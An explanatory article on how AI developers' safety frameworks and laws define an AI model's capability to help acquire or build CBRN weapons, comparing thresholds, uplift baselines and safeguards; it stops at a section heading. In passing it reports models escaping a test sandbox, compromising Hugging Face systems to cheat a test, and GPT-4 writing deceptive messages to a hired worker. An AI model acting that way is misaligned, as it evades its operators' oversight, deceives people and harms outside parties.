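# When AI Systems Can Obtain or Build Weapons: How Risk Frameworks Define the Capability and Measure Uplift

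## The 2023 definition and the ideas behind it

Weapons acquisition is a dangerous capability that an AI model might have, the ability to gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones. People worry about this in general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which developers train for a wide range of tasks. The ability to teach university chemistry or plan an experiment might also be useful to someone planning a mass killing, and developers have only rough control over which abilities a model gains in training. Since 2023, several AI companies have published policies on when weapons acquisition calls for extra protection, and lawmakers have begun to write their own rules. Most of these texts deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because few other weapons can kill on such a scale.

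The term "weapons acquisition" comes from a table of nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The other eight include cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and long-horizon planning. The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, which probably helped their terms spread.

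### What the entry claims

The entry is three sentences long and contains at least four separate abilities.

The 2023 definition covers four abilities. The first is to "gain access to existing weapons systems". Somebody else already has the finished weapon, so the relevant skills would be things like intrusion, deception or purchase, and science need not be involved. The second is contributing to building new weapons, for example by assembling a bioweapon "(with human assistance)", and the third is giving a person actionable instructions for doing the same. The fourth is making, or significantly assisting with, scientific discoveries "that unlock novel weapons". Novel weapons are of a kind that nobody has made before, while new ones may be fresh copies of weapons that states developed decades ago.

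A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might write competent instructions but be useless at original research, and an evaluator who tested either skill would learn almost nothing about whether the model could get into a military network. Shevlane and colleagues also do not say how much contribution is too much, and "contribute to" could cover anything from proofreading a document to designing the device. They present the table as a non-exhaustive list of what each capability "could include", so it works better as a guide to what to test than as a threshold.

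In the bioweapon example, the model assembles the weapon and the human assists. Most later definitions reverse these roles, so that a human attacker wants a weapon and the model helps. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When it compared its members' policies for *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), it found slight variations on one core question, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Campaigns for AI "red lines", limits that no developer should cross, use similar language. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the capabilities they single out, and the one about weapons is "assistance in producing weapons".

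It would be too strong to say that the model-as-helper was a later invention. Instructions are for somebody, and the 2023 entry already had them. In a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, wrote of future systems that might "design or acquire weapons" or else assist humans with such tasks. Both roles were there from the start, and the people who drafted thresholds mostly took up one of them. (Mostly, because OpenAI's policy also has a clause for a model that completes the work without human intervention.)

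Drafters may have focused on human misuse partly because it is easier to test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that risks from human misuse may be easier to evaluate than risks from AI systems that act autonomously in misaligned ways, which may prove intractable to evaluate. To test for misuse, an evaluator can give a person a chatbot and observe what the person does with it. That drafters had this reason is a guess. A simpler explanation is that the models of 2023 and 2024 mainly produced text for people to read, and drafters wrote about the systems they had.

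### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to ask to what extent a model is *capable* of causing extreme harm and to what extent it has the *propensity* to do so. Capability is what the model can do when someone draws out its best performance, while propensity is what it tends to do. They call tests of propensity "alignment evaluations", since alignment usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

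The difference matters a good deal for weapons. If a model refuses to help a user with a chemical weapon, the refusal is evidence about its propensity but hardly any about its capability, since a model can decline whether it knows a great deal or nothing useful. Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the behaviours for alignment evaluations to check, along with whether the model seeks power, resists being shut down, or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it.

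A capability test therefore has to measure what a model can do even when it would normally refuse. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that evaluators draw out latent capabilities, for instance by wording requests carefully or training the model further. They warn that tests run at the end of a long development process may reveal little about the underlying model if its developer has already trained it to be safe. Even a model that cooperates fully can be more capable than anyone thinks. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A poor result on a weapons test may therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

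### Misuse and misalignment

Once the capability exists, it can lead to harm through misuse, when a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, or through misalignment, when the model uses its capabilities harmfully without anyone intending it. Shevlane adds that the two can combine.

Neither capability nor misalignment implies the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. A model may also break rules while trying to be helpful and endanger nobody. CSIS's example of both occurring together is a cyber incident from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where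 they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident did not involve a CBRN weapon, but it shows a capable model doing something harmful that its operators had not asked for, which the 2023 table could describe only as a possibility.

The 2023 definition of weapons acquisition covers both a terrorist who consults a model and a model that seeks a weapon on its own. Shevlane and colleagues left two other kinds of risk out of scope. The first is structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. They accept that testing a model reveals less about this risk. The second is incompetence, where a model performs an important task badly. If a model's bad advice caused a laboratory accident, that would count as incompetence, however serious the accident.

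### How large a harm

The paper concerns "extreme" risks, which Shevlane and colleagues define roughly as those on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also allow a non-numerical measure, the level of disruption to the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states.

The weapons entry needs this qualifier. Without it, the entry would cover a model that helped somebody get a single rocket launcher, which would fall several orders of magnitude short of the harm the paper is about. The qualifier excludes most weapons and leaves some or all of the CBRN categories. Harm on this scale is also hard to cause, and Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail. This can be read as reassuring, because a model would have to help such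 a group a great deal. But if the difficulty is what has protected people so far, anything that reduces it deserves attention, so it can also be read as a reason to worry. Only measuring how much models help can decide between these readings.

The authors derive a rule of thumb from capability and scale. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment.

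Harm requires both a capability and somebody or something that applies it to a bad end. An estimate of the risk would multiply the two, but the second factor is very hard to estimate because it depends on how many people want to build a biological weapon, how many of them will use this product, and how often the safety training will fail. The word "assuming" sets that factor to one, so the heuristic classifies the model on capability alone. The classification determines how strong the protections must be before the developer deploys the model. It does not forbid anything, so it can be useful even if it exaggerates the risk, given that nearly all users of any model are harmless. Shevlane and colleagues ask for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Developers take propensity and protection into account at this stage, so they can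 call a model highly dangerous and still think that releasing it under the right controls is safe.

### Who supplies the missing skills

Another part of the same paper creates a difficulty for the heuristic. The heuristic requires a model's capabilities to be "sufficient" for extreme harm, but Shevlane and colleagues also say that the user, other humans or other AI systems can sometimes supply specific capabilities. Shevlane's summary includes a diagram in which the model, the user or an outsider can supply each of the skills that a harmful project needs. The will to use those skills for harm comes from the user, the model, or both.

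A model that cannot build a weapon alone may be able to do so with help from people or other tools. It can't do laboratory work itself, but it may have a user who has a laboratory and lacks the theory. If both lack something, they may be able to hire someone who can provide it, and that person need not know what the job is for. An early test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, touched on this possibility. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, used the model to generate deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also checked whether GPT-4 could purchase certain chemical compounds, which is close to acquisition in the everyday sense. A model may also become able to do more later without being changed itself because, as the paper points out, it might use as tools other models that do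 not exist yet.

Whether a model's capabilities are sufficient depends on who is using it. If the model has to manage everything alone, almost no model will count as highly dangerous until very late. If it may have any partner, the bar falls to nearly nothing, because a state weapons programme with its own scientists and facilities needs so little from a model that an ordinary search engine might qualify. CSIS pictures the problem as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs already in place (expertise, money, equipment, staff), AI adds a few more, and the risk depends on how far the actor still is from the harmful outcome. The same model can therefore pose very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, takes the same general view that AI risk arises from a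 model's interactions with resources, people and institutions as well as from the model in isolation.

Applying the heuristic requires someone to name the partner. Later drafters named a type of attacker as the partner and asked how much better that attacker does with the model than without it. They call this difference uplift.

### Thresholds, safeguards and frameworks

A capability is *dual-use* when it serves both good and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum observes that models which may speed up the discovery of medical treatments may also make biological threats easier to create. Developers therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting dilemma in cybersecurity, where helpful and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart and safeguards that refuse too much hinder defenders.

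Tests for dangerous capabilities are also dual-use. Shevlane and colleagues warn that others could use the test questions to train their own models, and that a published result could encourage a weapons programme merely by showing that something can be done. They recall a remark that the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Some details are deliberately left out of the public evidence on weapons.

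A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which a developer must take some action. The Frontier Model Forum compares it with other types of threshold. A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can estimate those numbers reliably. A compute threshold is based on the amount of processing power used in training, which is simple to measure but only loosely connected to danger. An outcome-based threshold is based on how much the model would contribute to a particular threat scenario. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between what is measurable and what matters, and reports that they are the most common type for biological risk.

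*Safeguards* are the protections that a threshold requires. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the deployed model.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy tying thresholds to safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the history of these policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon covered the whole CBRN range,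 OpenAI and Meta covered chemical and biological weapons, and the smaller developers Magic and G42 covered only biological weapons.

Shevlane and colleagues mentioned "dangerous capability thresholds" almost in passing. In their illustration, a developer whose model crossed one would tell the other developers. Elsewhere in the paper they recommended stronger responses to worrying test results, such as pausing a training run or holding back a release, but they left open which result should trigger which response. The frameworks are meant to settle this in advance. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, for example, a model that reaches the lower of two thresholds cannot be deployed until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. One that reaches the upper threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Because these requirements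 depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, the exact wording of the threshold matters more than it did in a table of examples.

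## How AI developers word the threshold

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members ask much the same core question about biological threats. But each developer still has to decide who the attacker is, how much help is too much, which weapons count and how much harm would have to be possible. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have given different answers and have revised them several times.

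Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, but its wording on chemical and biological weapons dates from 26 May. Anthropic abbreviates its two thresholds as CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and applies until OpenAI publishes the rewrite it announced in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks alongside cybersecurity and loss of control, replaced its Frontier AI Framework. The last row of the table below describes version 1.1 of the older framework.

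In the safeguards column, ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that it activated in May 2025. The numbered security levels come from RAND, an American research institute, and describe how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft. According to Anthropic (2026), level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, and RAND considers this level impossible at present. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

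| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Which weapons | What harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Known chemical or biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Anthropic's own plan: ASL-3 protections or better. For the whole industry: a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
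| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Novel chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Own plan: protections of at least ASL-3 strength over more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers. For the whole industry: protection that holds against well-resourced attackers, roughly RAND level 4 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the weapon | Known biological or chemical | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
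| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop the weapon, or complete the whole production cycle without people | A highly dangerous novel threat, or (without people) a regulated or novel biological one | Possibly millions of deaths | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Any CBRN | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Security level 2+, and a safety case before external deployment |
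| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Any CBRN | Significant but not severe | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, without a safety case |
| Meta, version 1.1 (since replaced) | State and non-state actors of high or low skill | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Chemical or biological | A catastrophic outcome | A stop to development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |

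### Whom the model helps

For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person, someone with a technical education but no specialist experience. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as its example, while OpenAI specifies a basic *relevant* technical background. A mechanical engineer therefore fits Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's. This could affect test results, because an evaluator could recruit either engineers or biology graduates and claim to have followed Anthropic's wording, and the engineers would probably get less far with a biological task. Anthropic also writes of "individuals or groups", and several graduates can divide the work.

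Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources instead. Someone with a doctorate in a relevant field and a small budget would count as one of its "low to medium resourced actors", but is too well trained to be a novice for OpenAI. A rich group of biology graduates could be novices for OpenAI, but may have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's category.

The attacker is much stronger in the thresholds for novel weapons. Anthropic describes its "well-resourced team" in a footnote as something like a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. It adds that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. OpenAI refers only to "an expert" and mentions neither a budget nor colleagues. If this expert works alone, the model would have to supply more than it would for Anthropic's team.

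A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, regardless of any human attacker's skills, if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and it then completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". Of the current texts, this comes closest to the 2023 idea of a model that assembles the weapon itself.

### How much help counts

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI quantifies how much help a model must give to meet the threshold. Anthropic uses "significantly" for known weapons, and OpenAI uses "meaningful". The difference between their verbs may matter more. OpenAI's threshold requires the assistance to *enable* novices to create the weapon, which suggests that they succeed, while Anthropic's requires the model to *help* them. If a model raised a graduate's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, that might be significant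 help, but it would be strange to say that the model had enabled the graduate to build a weapon, since the attempt would still fail 99 times out of 100. The companies may not read their own wording this strictly.

OpenAI's word "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened without the model. A novice without the model still has books, search engines and other software. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, but its threshold for known weapons gives no comparison date. The choice of baseline can determine whether a test result counts as uplift.

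Google DeepMind measures uplift by its consequences, counting any that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale in its reference scenarios (the attack paths it analyses). Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in a thousand. The additional expected harm is then 100 deaths a year, even though the attack will probably never happen. This measure captures what people worry about better than the word "significantly" does. But to apply it literally, an evaluator would need to estimate how often people attempt such attacks. Shevlane and colleagues avoided that estimate by telling developers to assume misuse.

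Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparison with human experts. The model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the bottleneck. A team could then use it to accomplish, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists" (a footnote gives hundreds as an example). "Functionally" presumably means that the model need not know everything the specialist knows, as long as the team gets as far with it as it would with the specialist. This standard is more concrete than an adverb but probably harder to test. Evaluators can recruit graduates for a trial, but these specialists are few, and no one should design a new weapon as a test.

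Meta's older wording was the most demanding. It defined thresholds by the extent to which a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome. Read literally, this would exclude a model that made an attack far easier if the attacker could have carried it out with another tool. It might also exclude two equally capable models from different companies, because neither would be unique.

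### Which weapons count

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both distinguish known weapons from novel ones. OpenAI defines High capabilities in general as those that significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that create a meaningful risk of a new way "with no ready precedent". In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) explained that new threats are worse because defences against them, such as vaccines, are much weaker or do not exist.

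OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous novel threat is one comparable to a new "CDC Class A" biological agent. OpenAI describes this class, named after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as agents that spread easily and have high mortality. A model can also reach the Critical threshold by making a biological threat without human intervention, and this route covers *regulated* threats, which authorities already know about and control, as well as novel ones. Helping a novice make a known weapon is therefore a High capability, while making one without people could be Critical.

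Anthropic's CB-1 threshold refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a known weapon. The word "obtain" keeps part of the 2023 definition, in which a model might help somebody get an existing weapon. OpenAI's High threshold mentions only creation. Because Anthropic's wording says "and deploy", a model that helped produce a weapon but was useless for an attack would seem to fall short of CB-1, though it could still reach High.

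OpenAI's framework gives chemical weapons less attention than the category's name suggests. OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore cross the threshold without the main tests showing it. This may be unlikely, because general-purpose models tend to improve in both subjects together.

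Expert teams that want a *known* weapon fall between the thresholds. CB-1 concerns people with basic backgrounds, CB-2 concerns novel development, and OpenAI's two thresholds are split the same way. A model could save trained scientists a great deal of time on a weapon that states developed decades ago without crossing any of these four thresholds. Such a model would usually be of some use to novices too, so the gap may be small. Google DeepMind's wording covers these experts as long as their resources are modest, because it does not distinguish known from novel weapons and includes all four CBRN types.

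Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for automated research, which covers models that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests this threshold only for research on AI itself, because it believes that AI systems are probably strongest in that field and that the field is easier to assess.

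### The size of the harm

OpenAI gives the most exact numbers. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Shevlane and colleagues used the same financial figure for extreme risks, but set the human toll at tens of thousands of deaths. OpenAI's threshold for human harm is therefore roughly ten times lower, and lower still if most of the victims survive their injuries.

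Anthropic does not use numbers to define CB-1. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It is hard to see how a chemical weapon made by a few graduates could destabilise global systems, however many people it killed. Since the threshold includes chemical weapons, Anthropic probably means something less drastic by "catastrophic damages", but how much less is unclear.

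CB-2 is clearer because a footnote restricts it to weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions of people. OpenAI writes that spreading the ability to create a threat as severe as those it describes under Critical could also cause millions of deaths, so the two companies' upper thresholds cover disasters of a similar size.

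Google DeepMind's two levels differ mainly in the size of the harm. The critical level concerns severe harm, and the tracked level concerns a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The attackers, scenarios and baseline are the same for both. A model might reach the tracked level because it makes small attacks easier, even if its developer sees no plausible route from that to a mass-casualty attack.

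### What follows when a model crosses

OpenAI states the consequences of reaching a threshold most firmly. A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. To show that the safeguards are sufficient, the company can argue that malicious users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards for Critical models. It promises to halt further development until it does, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

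Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that filter harmful requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously for CB-1 but does not guarantee it, since attackers adapt. It makes no such prediction for CB-2. It also says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations as a whole unilaterally.

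CB-2 is weaker than it looks because a model could cross it without triggering Anthropic's promise to delay development or deployment. Anthropic makes this promise for certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But an appendix limits the promise to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic does write that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

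Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+" for models at its critical level. This is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company reasons that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging because defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, but that the actors who would gain the most from the model are unlikely to be good enough hackers to steal it. The second point is only partly convincing, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, which would give the weaker actors access too.

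All three companies can also take competitors into account, so what a threshold requires in practice can depend on what the least careful developer has done. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can judge a release acceptable partly because similar models with few protections are already public. Anthropic can make the same kind of argument, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report that contains it.

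### OpenAI's revision of 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered the whole CBRN range and used four risk levels. A model rated Low was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A model rated Medium gave meaningfully better assistance to existing experts who wanted to create a known threat. OpenAI considered the danger at Medium limited because such people already have considerable expertise and a reputation.

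A model reached OpenAI's High level if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave enough assistance for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. It reached Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known threat, or if it could use tools and equipment to complete the whole process without people. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

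OpenAI cut the four levels to two in April 2025. It dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Under the 2023 text, however, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or below once protections were in place. The new text has a similar effect, but it instead requires that safeguards for a High model sufficiently minimise the risk.

The more consequential changes are to the definitions of the two surviving levels. A model used to reach High if it helped an expert develop even a weak novel threat, which OpenAI valued as an early sign that catastrophic new threats might follow. The current framework doesn't cover that case, because High is now about known threats and Critical requires a highly dangerous new one. It also no longer mentions complete beginners. In 2023, a model that could guide anyone to a known weapon was at Critical, and OpenAI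 would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. Under the current wording the same model would be High, because High has no upper limit on how much the model helps and Critical no longer mentions known weapons made by people. OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing the model but would not have to halt its development.

Some of the edits made the text stricter about evidence. OpenAI added the comparison with 2021 tools and the word "known" to the High threshold. It also introduced general criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, the outcome must be out of reach with existing tools, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says it drew these criteria partly from Meta's framework. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for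 further research, mainly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the aim as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as minimising them sufficiently.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. When the third version appeared, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation. If a critical level is narrow, however, a developer may pay less attention to everything below it. In April 2026 the company added the tracked levels, which Flynn and colleagues present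 as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels and the higher security standard improvements, but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Meta describes its new framework as a significantly updated and more rigorous version of the old one. According to Meta, the revision broadens the risks it evaluates, notably by adding a section on loss of control, and strengthens how it makes deployment decisions. The framework also introduces Safety & Preparedness Reports, and Meta has published one for its model Muse Spark.

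### Anthropic's revisions

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024 had a single CBRN threshold, and a model that crossed it needed ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, 2024). In March 2025 the company added a second threshold, for capabilities that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". The company says it did this to clarify which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, 2026). From then on, the policy covered uplift both to people with little training and to governments with weapons programmes.

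The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect that May and no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic explained that its concern at the lower CBRN threshold was large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft.

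In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old one had a simple if-then structure. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic said it abandoned this structure partly because the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and its main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security requirements without help.

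The rewrite replaced the two CBRN thresholds with two chemical and biological ones. The wording no longer mentioned radiological or nuclear weapons, or state programmes. Anthropic gave no reason for either change in its announcement. The February text on novel weapons kept a trace of the state threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, covered systems able to "significantly help threat actors" (for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams") create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with the potential for "catastrophic damages far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

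This wording lasted three months. Version 3.3, effective on 26 May 2026, replaced it with the current text about a model that substitutes for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic lowered the level of harm the threshold requires. In February the damage had to be far beyond that of COVID-19, but now a weapon as bad as COVID-19 is enough. Anthropic also raised the level of help required, from significant help to standing in for a scarce expert, and changed the attackers from a moderately resourced team to a well-resourced one. The old version was titled "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" but set a condition only on how destructive the weapon was, so obtaining an existing weapon of sufficient power would have counted. The new version matches its heading by requiring novel development and dropping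 the word "obtain". The footnote about the AI models of 2023 gives the threshold a fixed point of comparison, which it had lacked.

Anthropic's current wording makes the threshold harder to cross in some cases and easier in others. A model that saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, although the team still needs its leading specialist, would probably have crossed the February threshold but does not cross the current one. If a model fully replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as bad as COVID-19, it crosses the current threshold and would not have crossed the February one. Which change matters more depends on whether models can usefully assist weapons experts well before they can replace them. If they can, as seems likely from how AI has entered other kinds of research, there could be a period in which a model would cross the February threshold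 but not the current one.

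## How laws and official codes word it

Developers can reword their own thresholds, as Anthropic did twice in the first half of 2026 with its threshold for novel weapons, but they cannot edit the definitions that lawmakers and officials write. The first of these definitions came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, contains another. Three American states have also passed laws. The California Legislature passed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers rewrote through the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026.

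| Text | What the model does | Weapons | Size of harm | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts | CBRN | A serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Report large training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU code | Enables attacks or accidents | CBRN | No minimum | Assess and mitigate the risk around major decisions | Voluntary, but the duties it explains have applied since August 2025 |
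| California, SB 53 | Gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon | CBRN | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | CBRN | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
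| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | CBRN | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties starting in 2028 |

### The executive order of 2023

Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security. Its first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. A model that helped only trained scientists would not have matched this example, but it could still have met the definition because the list of examples was not exhaustive.

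The definition had little practical effect. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether or not anyone had shown that the model could help with a weapon. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes this as a rule motivated by a model's effects but triggered by the inputs used to train it. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the order's drafters had seen that a small model could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

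### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, the European Commission also draws on the code when it judges what those companies do instead.

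ALLAI (2025) notes that an appendix to the code singles out four risks for particular attention, including CBRN. The CBRN entry covers the risk of enabling attacks "or accidents". This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design and acquisition to use. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR's sample policy for developers, repeats the phrase "or accidents" and applies the same two tests to cyberattacks.

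The second test reaches people whom the executive order's example left out. A group that can already build a weapon faces few barriers to entry, but a model might still help it build a more harmful one. The word "accidents" widens the entry further, since the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues excluded harm from a model's incompetence. The Commission described the danger more narrowly in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The release referred to "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons", which leaves out impact and two of the four weapon types.

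Signatories have to consider CBRN risk whether or not they suspect their model is dangerous. Before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, they identify the risks and then complete several further steps. They accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They can largely decide for themselves how to evaluate and document biological risk.

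### One definition in three states

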